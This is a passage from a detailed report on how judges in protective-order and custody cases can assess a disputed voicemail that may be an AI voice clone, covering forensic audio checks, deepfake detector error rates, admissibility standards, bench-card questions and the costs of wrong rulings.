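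Mains electricity alternates at about 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and recordings made near wiring or appliances sometimes pick up a faint hum at that frequency. The frequency constantly drifts slightly, in the same way across a whole power grid. An examiner with a log of the grid's frequency can match the drift to a date and time, and a break in the hum may reveal a cut. This method is unlikely to work on A's voicemail because forty seconds is usually too short for a reliable match, and traditional phone lines carry only frequencies of about 300 to 3,400 cycles a second, which removes the hum and leaves at most some faint multiples of it. Playing a recording aloud and capturing it on another device can also add a new hum, which would date the copy rather than the original.

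Examiners can also look for inconsistent echo. A voice in a tiled kitchen echoes differently from a voice in a parked car, so a sentence from one place inserted into a recording from another may sound wrong or measure differently. SWGDE has examiners ask about the acoustics of the place where the recording was made, and they may need to visit it. Echo analysis is most useful for a long recording of a conversation across a room. A voicemail contains little echo to measure because the caller holds the phone close to the mouth. A forger can also add real echo by playing the fake through a speaker in the right room and re-recording it.

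Video gives an examiner more to check than audio does. Each camera sensor has tiny flaws that leave a fixed pattern of noise in its pictures, so an examiner who has the phone can check whether it shot the video. Heavy compression weakens the pattern, as do the stabilisation and image processing in modern phones. The examiner can also check whether lip movements match the speech and whether shadows and reflections are consistent.

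None of these tests catches a voice clone played over a phone line into A's voicemail, because the file would have the structure and compression the examiner expects.

### Comparing the voice with known speech

A voice examiner compares the disputed recording with a known one, listens to melody, pace and voice quality, measures features such as pitch, and usually runs speaker-recognition software. The result is often a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 30 means that the similarities are 30 times as probable if the same person spoke in both recordings as if two different people did. The known recordings should resemble the disputed one as closely as possible, so if the speaker in a disputed voicemail is shouting, the known speaker should ideally be shouting in some of them.

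Univaso and San Segundo (2025) write in *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* that short clips and poor sound used to be the main difficulties in forensic voice comparison. They tested a speaker-recognition system used by forensic laboratories of Argentina's Supreme Court and National Gendarmerie. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often, was 6% when all the recordings were genuine and 20% when the system compared genuine recordings with clones. The test used only 24 clips of 12 public figures, so the exact figures mean little, but one would expect clones to raise the error rate.

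A high ratio cannot show that a human spoke, because it only compares how well the evidence fits the same speaker versus a different one. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences by having a practising Czech forensic examiner analyse 20 recordings of four public figures with the usual tools. The examiner knew that some were partly or wholly synthetic. The genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Four wholly synthetic recordings made with YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, all scored below 1, and the examiner flagged every one.

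Four complete fakes that the researchers made in 2024 with ElevenLabs' cloning service were harder to detect. Two received ratios of 32.7 and 14.9, well inside the genuine range, and the examiner flagged neither. The researchers also made four recordings in which ElevenLabs generated only one of the four sentences. The examiner missed three of these recordings, probably in part because the ratio covers the whole recording and most of it was real. A threat inserted into a real call, as in the British case, may therefore be harder to detect with this method than a completely fake message.

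The voice comparison can still help B if the voice belongs to a mimic or to A's new partner, because the likelihood ratio should then be low. If B claims the voice is a clone, a high ratio is only weak evidence for A, because a good clone would also produce one.

### Detection software

A detector is a program trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic media. It returns a score, often as a percentage, usually without reasons an examiner could check.

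Until recently most detectors did well on the data their developers chose and badly on anything else. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. They measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC of open-source detectors was lower than on older academic test sets by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. One audio detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

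The best commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of the audio and 78% of the video. The audio figure may be too high, because when the researchers could not trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. However, people had submitted many of the clips because they were unsure whether the clips were real. Recordings disputed in court are selected in a similar way, so this test may be more useful to a judge than one with random clips.

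Audio detectors have improved very quickly since then. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, runs a leaderboard with 4,524 short English clips, half real and half from about 25 speech generators, and keeps the answers secret. In May 2026 only two detectors scored above 95%. By 29 October, 13 of 28 did, according to Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, who work for the company that came first. The detectors still differ enormously:

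| Detector | Accuracy | Real speech wrongly flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Reality Defender's figures exclude the 17% of clips for which it gave no score. Nine of the 11 publicly downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63%, so a parent who runs a free model at home may get results little better than chance.

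It is uncertain how well the top scores would carry over to A's voicemail. The genuine clips come from audiobooks and from volunteers reading sentences, and none contains anyone shouting into a phone. The average clip lasts 4.8 seconds. Podonos has released two versions of the test that imitate phone calls but had published no results for them by the October release. In Neural Defend's own test on ASVspoof 5, a public research dataset, ARCAS 290M was at least 99.69% accurate in each of the 12 compression and telephone conditions. That is encouraging, but a court would want the same result from calls left on a real voicemail system.

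Univaso and San Segundo tried to reproduce the sort of damage that evidence suffers. They gave Hive's detector a cloned sentence in Spanish, and it returned a 100% likelihood of cloning. Adding a babble of other voices, much quieter than the speaker, lowered the score to 5%, and louder babble lowered it to 0%. Distortion from excessive volume lowered it to 52% and then 0%. An angry person holding a phone close could easily cause that kind of distortion. Hive recognised all four genuine sentences in every condition. The researchers used one speaker and a handful of clips, but Hive also missed a large share of the fakes in the Podonos test, which is consistent with these results.

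Video detectors seem to be further behind. *Authenticity in Courts* (2025), a summary by Northwestern University's Buffett Institute of a meeting of about thirty judges, lawyers and scholars, calls most detectors unreliable, particularly for video. The newest published figures come mainly from developers. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 on the images from Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above the best commercial result of 0.90 in the original tests, and stronger results on older collections of face-swap videos. Chandra and colleagues found that the accuracy of open-source detectors fell by 31% when a video mixed real and altered faces. This matters in family cases because a faked video of a kitchen argument might well show one parent unaltered and the other with an altered face.

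Chatbots are worse than detectors at identifying fakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on photos of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged furniture and receipts. The models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the strongest image generator. A chatbot's statement that a photo looks genuine is therefore almost no evidence that it is.

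### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine files. A court runs it on 1,000 files, of which 20 are fake. It flags 18 fakes and 98 of the 980 genuine files, so only 16% of the 116 flagged files are fake. If 300 of the 1,000 files are fake, the same detector flags 270 fakes and 70 genuine files, so 79% of the 340 flagged files are fake. The other 30 fakes are among the 660 files it did not flag.

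In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds that a file is fake by nine, because the detector flags fakes nine times as often as genuine files. The cases differ only in the odds before the flag. Nobody knows what share of disputed recordings in family courts is fake, so a judge assessing a single voicemail has to estimate those odds from the rest of the evidence.

A detector that correctly classifies 90% of both real and fake recordings can leave a judge with very different probabilities, depending on the other evidence. If B's phone company recorded a 55-second call to A at the right minute, a judge might put the chance that the voicemail is fake at 10% before seeing the detector's result. A flag would raise that to 50%, and a clean result would lower it to about 1%. If the company has no record of a call and the judge thinks a fake is as likely as not, a flag would raise the chance to 90%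 and a clean result would lower it to 10%. A judge who hears that the detector is "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged voicemail is 90% likely to be fake has unknowingly assumed that it was 50% likely to be fake before the test.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters which product was used. On the Podonos clips, Hive flags fakes about 29 times as often as real speech, so its flag is strong evidence, but its clean result is weak because it misses so many fakes. Reality Defender flags fakes less than twice as often as real speech, so its flag is weak evidence, while its clean result is stronger. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* advises buyers to ask which error would harm them most, but in a protective order case either error can be disastrous.

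These ratios apply only if the error rates hold for the recording in question. If compression and shouting meant a detector caught only 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 30% of genuine voicemails, a flag would only double the odds that the recording was fake, and the judge who started at 10% would end at 18%.

Running several detectors helps less than it seems to, because they may make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that the errors of their four AI models were strongly correlated. Running several detectors also lets a party submit only the results that help their case. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of genuine files and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a genuine voicemail would be 65%. B could then submit a report that flagged it and withhold the rest.

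### What people can hear and see unaided

Judges will often have only the recording, without an examiner or software to help them. In experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners recognised about 61% of clones as AI-generated. The clips averaged about five seconds, and the researchers built each clone from just two recorded prompts. Longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, so a listener might do somewhat better with a 40-second rant than those figures suggest, although cloning has also improved in the two years since.

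Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a much larger test as an online game, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about speech from 138 synthesis systems. Compared with a similar game from 2021, accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust real voices more, though some of the fall may be due to the use of different genuine clips in the two games. If they are right, a judge who relies on listening alone could harm a party with a genuine recording as easily as one targeted by a fake.

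Other listeners err in the opposite direction. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports that listeners consistently tended to call clones human. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 participants detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance rates. Because listeners err in both directions, a judge cannot correct for bias simply by being more or less suspicious.

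Practice makes people slightly better at recognizing cloned voices. Müller and Choong's players, who were told the right answer after each clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, then stopped improving at around 20 rounds. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. A half-day course is unlikely to teach judges to recognize cloned voices by ear.

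Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the Barrington study, is probably the best-known expert in this field. In June 2026 he told *The New York Times* "I feel like I'm going blind", according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's profile. He had begun to fail his own tests of whether media was real or AI-generated. He also told his students that he was still confident in his abilities but that each investigation takes time. These remarks cast doubt on a quick look or listen, even by him, but not on his full examinations. A judge should be wary of an expert who testifies mainly that a voice "sounds synthetic".

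### Tests of the examiners themselves

The study by Malinka and colleagues seems to be the only direct test of forensic voice examiners on modern voice clones. It had two participants, out of three people in the Czech Republic who routinely did this work. Besides the casework exercise, both examiners listened to recordings without tools and judged whether each sentence was genuine or synthetic. On the Czech recordings, one examiner classified all 16 genuine sentences correctly but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences in recordings made entirely with ElevenLabs. The other caught all 16 fake sentences but labelled 11 of the 16 genuine ones as synthetic.

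Neither examiner made a mistake with high confidence, which is reassuring because a good examiner should recognize when they can't tell. On the English version, they clearly outperformed 82 ordinary listeners on recordings faked entirely with ElevenLabs, but the ordinary listeners did better on recordings in which only one sentence came from the older software. The test was too small to show how often examiners err, but it does show that a different examiner could reach the opposite opinion about the same voicemail.

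Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate, but they base this on how often their own labellers agreed with each other. Labellers can agree and still be wrong, and these labellers could search the web for the original clip, which isn't possible with a private voicemail. For images, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, found that two investigators with law enforcement experience did much better than six free tools. With only two investigators tested, this is limited evidence for paying a person instead of uploading a photo to a website.

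Laboratories can check their staff with proficiency tests, in which examiners analyse material whose origin the organiser knows. The *CTS Forensics Program* entry in EPTIS, a database of such tests, lists an American test in audio analysis. Earnshaw et al. (2026), who are planning exercises for British laboratories, note that the European network offers its members speech and audio tests. None of these organisers appears to have published results for AI voices. B's lawyer can ask whether an examiner has ever been tested on them, but it would not be unusual if the examiner had not.

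### Getting an expert's opinion admitted

Under federal Rule 702, a party offering a qualified expert's opinion must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested factors for judges to consider, including whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards for using it, and its acceptance among specialists. Most states follow *Daubert* or a similar test. Others, including California, New York and Washington, keep a version of the older *Frye* (1923) test, which requires that the relevant scientific community generally accept a new technique.

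A's sister only has to meet the sufficiency standard to identify B's voice by ear, while B's examiner, who may have spent days on the file, has to meet a higher one. The difference is odd but makes some sense, because anyone can understand the limits of a sister's opinion, while few people can recognize a bad technical one.

Examination of a file's structure, compression and edits should usually pass either test, since SWGDE and its European counterpart have written standards for it. AI detectors are more open to challenge. Malinka and colleagues know of no established forensic workflow that combines a test of who is speaking with a separate, validated test of whether the speech is synthetic, and an opponent in a *Frye* state would quote that. In 2024 a Washington trial judge in *State v. Puloka* used the *Frye* test to exclude a phone video that an expert had enhanced with AI software, because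 forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. A judge could exclude a detector's score for the same reason.

A judge deciding whether B's expert may rely on a detector should start with its error rates. The expert should state how often the detector misses fakes, how often it flags genuine speech, at what threshold, and who ran the test, rather than give only a single accuracy figure. The judge should also ask how many other detectors the expert tried. Unless someone has calibrated the detector on similar material, a score of "83% likely fake" is a number on the vendor's own scale, not a probability.

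Detectors can fail on audio unlike their training data. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard dataset did worse than chance on unfamiliar audio. Vendors may refuse to disclose what they trained on, but they can at least say whether it included telephone speech, the speaker's language and recent cloning services. They should also give the software version, because a benchmark from before the last update tested a different version. NIST, the US standards agency, is developing guidance that would have laboratories retest their tools after every software update, according to its *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, which also calls for "dirty" test material such as low-quality surveillance footage.

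The question most likely to expose a weak opinion is whether the detector was tested on recordings like the one in dispute. *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a detector that had learned from celebrities' faces and did significantly worse on other people. For the voicemail, the expert could build a fair test by having B leave a dozen real messages in A's mailbox, some of them shouted, and then playing clones of B's voice into the same mailbox over the same network. If the detector could tell the real messages from the clones, its result on the disputed message would be meaningful. Malinka and colleagues recommend this kind of case-specific check. It needs A's cooperation or a court order, and it adds to an examiner's bill that many parents already could not pay.

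These rules apply in full mainly at a custody trial. In a Washington protective order hearing, the judge may consider a printout from a detection website without expert testimony, but should give it very little weight. A proposed federal Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability test to machine output offered without an expert. In English family courts, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence in a children case, and the judge must find the evidence necessary to resolve the case justly. Canadian courts also require expert evidence to be necessary. Where necessity is required, it makes sense to start with the phone company's records, which may make an examiner unnecessary.

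When nobody can create test material that resembles the disputed recording, Malinka and colleagues say the examiner should report its origin as inconclusive rather than rely on a raw detector score. That may well be the right opinion for a 40-second voicemail that has been exported and forwarded twice. B's lawyer will be tempted to present it as "the expert could not rule out a deepfake", and A's lawyer as "the expert found no evidence of one". Although both statements would be true, neither should influence the judge's decision.

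## Ruling on a disputed recording

A judge may have to rule on A's voicemail when A asks for an ex parte order, again at the full protective order hearing a few weeks later, and again at the custody trial, perhaps a year after that. B may deny leaving it just as firmly each time, but at each later stage the judge can check more and a wrong order does more harm.

### Would a judge sign every time?

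Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told NBC News in 2025 that his wife could use cheap software to fake a threatening message in his voice and take it to any courthouse in the country. He predicted that a judge would sign the restraining order "every single time" and that the accused would "lose everything". The ABA Journal's *Deepfakes mean 'everyone will have to expert up'* (2026) quotes Stephen Embry, a former defence lawyer, as saying that if a husband brings a tape of his wife threatening him, or the reverse, the judge will think it is "probably valid".

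Judges refuse these orders fairly often. Collins and Christopher (2026), in *Civil Domestic Violence and Interpersonal Protection Cases Filed/Disposed CY 2025*, counted 21,636 domestic violence petitions in Kentucky in 2025. Judges issued an emergency order on 72% of them, refused 19%, and summoned the other party to a hearing on the rest without making an order in the meantime. The Connecticut Bar Foundation (2026) reports that judges granted about 70% of the ex parte requests with a known outcome in its legal aid programme. In California, where a refusal does not cancel the hearing, Sonoma County Superior Court's *Family Law Ex Parte Results* (2026) lists some requests as "Denied with court date".

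Individual judges differ far more than these averages suggest. In Jefferson County, which includes Louisville, 133 of the 140 domestic petitions assigned to one judge led to an emergency order, compared with 37 of the 129 assigned to another. The assigned judge may not have made every decision, but A's chances seem to depend heavily on who reads the petition.

None of these counts separates petitions with recordings from those without. A sworn statement with a threatening voicemail attached probably succeeds much more often than average, so Schlegel may be nearly right about his own example. But a cloned voicemail adds less at this stage than he implies. The average Kentucky petition already has a 72% chance of an emergency order, so a clone could raise that by at most 28 percentage points. *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* points out that knowingly offering a deepfake almost always requires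 a witness to commit perjury, a lawyer to defraud the court, or both. Someone prepared to lie under oath could often get a temporary order without a cloned recording. The clone is more useful at the full hearing, where B can answer and A's word may not be enough.

Most respondents do not lose everything under a protective order. Maryland judges granted 823 final protective orders in April 2026, according to the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *Domestic Violence Monthly Summary Reporting* (2026). Of these, 99.6% required the respondent to surrender firearms, but only 30% made the respondent move out and 24% awarded custody. The custody figure understates the risk to parents because the orders presumably include many couples without children. Some respondents had probably already left the home, which would lower the move-out figure.

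### What a judge can do before hearing from B

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) publishes bench cards, short guides that judges can use during a hearing. NCSC's *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* describes one that covers emergency decisions made on one side's evidence. The card concerns warrants, but a judge reading A's petition has the same difficulty, because A may need protection tonight and an order restricts B's liberty before B has responded.

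The quickest check is to question A under oath. In five minutes, the judge can ask A to open the phone's voicemail list and show the entry, then ask who else knows the passcode, how A copied the message, and what A and B had been arguing about. A practised liar can answer all of this, but A is then committed to details that B's phone bill may contradict two weeks later. Courts that decide these requests on paper would have to call A in or arrange a video link.

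In Connecticut, a judge ruling ex parte can also consider publicly available court records, under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 815a*. An earlier protective order against B would make the threat more believable whether or not the voicemail is genuine.

If doubts remain, the judge can limit the order to what A's safety requires. Forbidding B to contact or approach A does fairly little harm to an innocent B if they already live apart. Suspending all contact between B and the child does much more harm, and the judge could instead allow video calls or visits at a supervised centre until the hearing. Having B hand over any guns is a serious restriction, but the police can return them, and leaving them with a dangerous B could be fatal.

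An early hearing date limits the harm from a wrong order. In Connecticut, an ex parte order usually lasts 14 days, according to the Connecticut Judicial Branch's *Judicial Branch Statistics*, and state law requires a hearing within seven days in some cases involving firearms. Postponements can undo this benefit. UNC School of Government's *Civil Domestic Violence Protective Orders* describes *Hays v. Lewis*, in which a North Carolina judge issued a one-week order in March 2024 and the court then repeatedly postponed the hearing.

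A short deadline is of little use if the evidence arrives after it, so the judge should deal with the evidence on the same day as the order:

- A must keep the phone, the message and any copies.
- B must keep B's own phone and must not delete call or message history.
- Each party must bring a call log for that Tuesday to the hearing. If a party cannot get one, the judge can authorise a subpoena to the phone company, limited to the calls between the two numbers.

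The last of these protects B most if the voicemail is fake, but B may be too shocked or too poorly advised to think of it.

The judge could also refuse the temporary order and set a hearing, as Kentucky judges did with about 10% of domestic petitions. When the recording is uncertain, this puts A at a disadvantage, because B would receive the petition and learn what A has alleged, while A would have no order to show the police if B came to the house. If the rest of A's statement is believable, a narrow order is safer.

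### Deciding the full hearing on other evidence

At the full hearing, the judge has to decide whether B more likely than not abused A, and can sometimes do that without deciding who left the voicemail. A sensible first step is to ask whether the other evidence alone proves abuse. If it does, the judge can grant the order and state that the order does not depend on the recording. If it does not, the outcome depends on the voicemail, and the judge has to rule on whether it is genuine.

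The remaining evidence might include a hospital record of a bruised arm, made in March before either parent had hired a lawyer, or an emergency call in which the operator could hear B shouting. The judge needs to check where each item came from. A police report that only repeats what A told an officer, or a doctor's note that A blamed B for the bruise, is still A's account and may add little to A's testimony, however official it looks. The doctor's own description of the bruise is separate from A's account.

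A history of abuse can also affect what a recording means. In the North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Salamah v. Elsayed* (2025), a man left a voicemail for the plaintiff's father, promising to "take the worst revenge" if a deadline passed and he had to go to court. The plaintiff took this as a threat because of the man's past physical abuse, earlier threats and requests for guns. The recipient also matters, because it is harder for a plaintiff to plant a voicemail on her father's phone than on her own.

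A history of threats is weaker evidence of who spoke. If B has threatened A before, B is more likely to have done so again, but A also knows what B's threats sound like and could write a convincing imitation. The judge can use the history to decide whether A needs protection, but should use other evidence, mainly phone company records, to decide whether B made this call.

Playing the voicemail again is unlikely to help. Grossman and Grimm describe a 2023 study in which being able to replay speech clips made little difference to how well listeners spotted the synthetic ones. *AI evidence in jury trials* (Runyon, 2025) reports Grossman's warning that a fabricated recording is hard to "unsee". She was talking about jurors, but a judge who heard the voicemail at the ex parte stage may also remember the threat long after deciding to give it no weight. Writing out the reasons for the order without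 mentioning the voicemail is a fair test of whether the other evidence is enough.

### An altered screenshot in North Carolina

In the North Carolina Court of Appeals case *Jay v. Jay* (2025), a protective order stood even after one of its exhibits was found to be false. Yanli Jay asked for the order in June 2023, alleging that her estranged husband, Gary Jay, had sexually assaulted her. The judge issued a one-week ex parte order, but the full hearing was postponed several times and took place ten weeks later.

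At that hearing she offered a screenshot of a text exchange and testified that nobody had modified it. His lawyer objected that a line was missing. The judge admitted the screenshot, heard both of them testify, and made a one-year order. Eleven days later, Gary Jay filed the full exchange, which contained two more messages from her: a smiling emoji and "Gary, I still love you." She admitted removing them. The judge refused to set the order aside, saying he was not convinced that she had meant to mislead the court. He added that there was "still ample evidence" without the screenshot.

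The appeal court upheld the order by two votes to one, relying on her written statement and her testimony. Judge Carpenter, dissenting, wrote that she had "arguably perjured herself" about the screenshot. He objected mainly to the form of the order, because the trial judge had crossed out parts of her typed statement and attached the rest as his findings. The North Carolina Supreme Court affirmed on that question alone in *Yanli Jay v. Gary Wayne Jay* (2026). It noted that the judge had struck the passages the testimony did not support, but repeated that specific written findings are the better practice.

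The outcome may well have been right, since the screenshot did not show an assault and a person can love someone who has assaulted them. But most of the "ample evidence" was the testimony and statement of a woman who had just admitted giving false evidence about an exhibit. Removing the screenshot from the file does not restore her credibility, and the trial judge should have explained why he still believed her about the assaults. He may have had good reasons, such as how the two parties testified, but his short order did not give them.

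The same problem would arise with A's voicemail. If the judge cannot tell whether it is genuine, they can set it aside and weigh A's testimony as before. If the judge finds that A fabricated it, A's testimony needs support from something A did not control, such as the hospital's description of the bruise.

In *Matter of M.S.*, by contrast, the videos were the county's only evidence of abuse, so it had none left once New York's highest court rejected them. An agency or parent who has other evidence should present it even if the recording seems conclusive.

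### The bench cards, applied to the voicemail

The NCSC and the Thomson Reuters Institute, a legal publisher's research group, have jointly published two bench cards on AI evidence. One is for cases where a party discloses using AI in its evidence, and the other is for cases where the opponent claims the evidence was secretly made with AI. According to NCSC's *AI-generated evidence*, the cards' questions cover the evidence's source, chain of custody, metadata and verification. Runyon's *Deepfakes on trial* adds possible alterations to that list and reports three more questions that Maura Grossman suggests judges ask themselves. The cards suggest questions but do not tell a judge how to rule.

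The judge should ask where the recording came from. A should be able to show the message in the phone's own voicemail list, with B's number and a time. If A has only an audio file that a friend sent, the judge should ask the friend how they got it.

*Who has had it since?* A might answer that the phone never left the house, that A exported the message on Wednesday, and that A's lawyer received the file on Friday. The judge should ask whether anyone else in the house can unlock the phone. These answers can rule out tampering by other people, but not by A.

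*Has anyone changed it?* Trimming and format conversion have innocent explanations, and the judge can ask for the untouched export. A might also have used an AI program to reduce hiss. If so, the judge would turn to NCSC's card *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, which uses the disclosed enhancement of a photo or audio as its example. Usually, the practical solution is to listen to the unenhanced version.

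*Does the metadata fit A's account?* A wrong date on an exported copy means little, but a date in the phone's voicemail list that conflicts with A's testimony is much more serious, and A should have a chance to explain the discrepancy.

*Can anything outside the file verify it?* This is the most useful question for the voicemail, and the phone company's records are the obvious place to look. If A hasn't brought any, the judge should ask what A did to get them.

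Grossman's first question is whether the evidence is too good to be true. A recording would be suspicious if the speaker gave their full name, the child's name and a threat that closely tracked the wording of the statute. But angry people do leave explicit threats, as the voicemail in *Salamah* suggests, so a judge should treat a very damning message as a reason to check it, not as evidence that it is fake.

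Grossman's other two questions are whether the original or the device is missing, and whether the explanation for that is complicated or implausible. These are good questions in most cases, but they can mislead in abuse cases. An abusive partner may smash or take a phone, and someone who flees at night may leave it behind. The explanation will then sound complicated even if it is true. The judge can ask for supporting evidence, such as a receipt for a new phone or a police report from that week.

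The judge should ask B similar questions about B's own phone and call log, since B knows these things and A does not. Runyon also reports that Erica Yew, the California judge, advises considering the witness's credibility and ordering people to appear in person when necessary. That is reasonable advice for testing A's account of the phone, though an honest witness may also be nervous.

If the answers leave the question open, NCSC suggests appointing a neutral expert. Yew notes that courts already keep experts on call to assess people's mental competence, and a court could keep a similar list of audio examiners. But Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge who spoke alongside Embry, doubted that anyone could justify the cost of forensic teams in state family cases, and Heaton and colleagues warn that investigating every disputed voicemail could slow the courts "to a crawl". An expert makes sense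 when the voicemail would decide the case, the phone records do not settle the dispute, and more than a short-term order is at stake, which usually means at the custody trial.

### Evaluators, guardians and the child's account

By the time of a custody trial, a custody evaluator or guardian ad litem may have formed an opinion about the voicemail. Courts sometimes appoint an evaluator, usually a psychologist or social worker, to interview the family and recommend an arrangement. They may also appoint a guardian ad litem to investigate and speak for the child's interests. Both often begin months before the trial, and each parent sends them material.

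Suppose A sends the voicemail to the evaluator in February. The evaluator hears what sounds like B threatening A, then interviews B, who denies it. The evaluator takes the denial as a refusal to accept responsibility and writes that B lacks insight and should see the child only under supervision. In September the judge excludes the voicemail because A has not shown that it is genuine. The recommendation still stands, and the judge may read it as a professional's independent opinion. There seems to be no documented case of an evaluator relying on a cloned voice, so this danger is an inference from how evaluators work. An evaluator who wrongly believes B may instead describe A as a parent who invents allegations.

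The best protection is to decide whether the recording is genuine before the evaluator starts. English family courts can hold a separate fact-finding hearing to do this. If the judge cannot decide first, the evaluator should state which conclusions depend on the voicemail and what the recommendation would be without it. B also needs to be able to question the evaluator. When a Connecticut judge considers a report from the court's family services unit at a protective order hearing, its author must be available to testify and be cross-examined, which is a sound rule for custody cases too. If the judge later finds that A faked the voicemail, deleting a few paragraphs from the evaluator's report is unlikely to be enough, because the fake may have affected every interview.

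The child's own account can be the best independent evidence. A ten-year-old's description of a parent shouting through the door on a particular weekend may be more useful than an audio examiner's analysis. But the account is only independent if nobody has played the recording to the child or described it. Grossman and Grimm cite an experiment in which people formed false memories of nonexistent film remakes after researchers told them about the remakes and showed them deepfake clips. Yew has raised a similar concern that video could corrupt a witness's memory. Children may be at least as suggestible, so an interviewer should start with open questions about home and avoid playing or mentioning the recording for as long as possible.

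In *Matter of M.S.*, the daughter was interviewed after police had found the videos, and she said she was "conflicted" and "confused" by the allegations and the description of the video. The Family Court gave her denials of abuse little weight because she cried, sat in silence and answered in whispers. That behaviour is consistent with abuse, but also with a 17-year-old hearing that the FBI has a video of her. Because the court had already accepted the videos, it could not interpret the interview neutrally.

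Circular corroboration can also arise when a child does report abuse. The New York Appellate Division has restated the rule in child protective cases that a child's out-of-court statement supports a finding only if other evidence corroborates it. If A's fake is the corroboration, and the child made the statement after A played the fake at home, both pieces of evidence come from the same source. The judge or guardian should therefore find out what the child knew about the recording, and when, before treating the statement and the recording as support for each other.

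### The cost of each mistake

| Decision | The judge believes a fake | The judge rejects a genuine recording |
|---|---|---|
| Ex parte request | B must avoid A, and perhaps the home and child, until the hearing | A may have no protection just as B learns of the petition |
| Full hearing | B spends months or years under an order and enters the custody case with a finding of abuse | A loses protection, and B can cite the ruling in the custody case |
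| Custody trial | The child may live with the parent who made the fake | The child may live with a parent who makes violent threats |

The judge can compare these harms using the probability, *p*, that B threatened A. An order is worth making if *p* times the harm of wrongly refusing it is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of wrongly granting it. If leaving a threatened A unprotected for two weeks is nine times as bad as keeping an innocent B away for the same time, the order is worth making whenever *p* is above 10%. At the custody trial, the two mistakes are much closer to equally harmful, because either one leaves the child with the wrong parent for years. If they are equally bad, *p* has to be above 50%.

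A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that B made the threat, and has no other evidence, should therefore sign a temporary order but should not take the child away from B based on the voicemail. These decisions are consistent even though the judge is equally unsure in both. Judges don't work with numbers like these, and the ratio of nine is only an illustration, but the standards of proof follow the same pattern, with a lower standard for the temporary order.

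If postponements extend an order from two weeks to ten and make a wrong order four times as harmful to B while the danger to A stays the same, the threshold rises from 10% to about 31%. The danger to A may continue too, so a judge should not simply let the order lapse. But each request to extend it is a reason to check for new evidence and to loosen terms that no longer seem necessary, such as a ban on seeing the child.

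A final protective order falls between the two. It usually lasts months, and in Maryland 735 of the 823 final orders ran six to twelve months. In a state like California, though, the finding of abuse behind the order can shift the custody case against an innocent B. A judge who would not take the child from B based on this voicemail should hesitate to base a finding of abuse on it, even in an order that will expire within a year.

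If the recording's authenticity is still in doubt by the custody trial, the judge may be able to infer something from that. A and B will have had months to get phone records, and a parent who could have produced them but did not should have to explain why. The explanation may be that nobody asked before the phone company deleted its call logs, which is one more reason for the first judge to order the records on the day A files.

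If the evidence is still evenly balanced at trial, A has not proved the threat. The judge may still worry that it was real. If the rest of the evidence supports protective terms, the judge can choose ones that are easy to reverse, such as supervised handovers, calls through a recorded app, and a review in three months. The written decision should state which findings depend on the voicemail, so that the next judge knows which parts of the order to reconsider if someone later proves that it was a clone or finds the original on an old phone.

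## Penalties and remedies after fabrication is found

If someone proves a year later that the voicemail was a clone, the court has to decide what to do about A, who submitted it, and B has to seek relief from the orders based on it. The best-known American ruling against people who submitted deepfakes ended their case, but that is rarely practical for a family judge.

### The *Mendones* order

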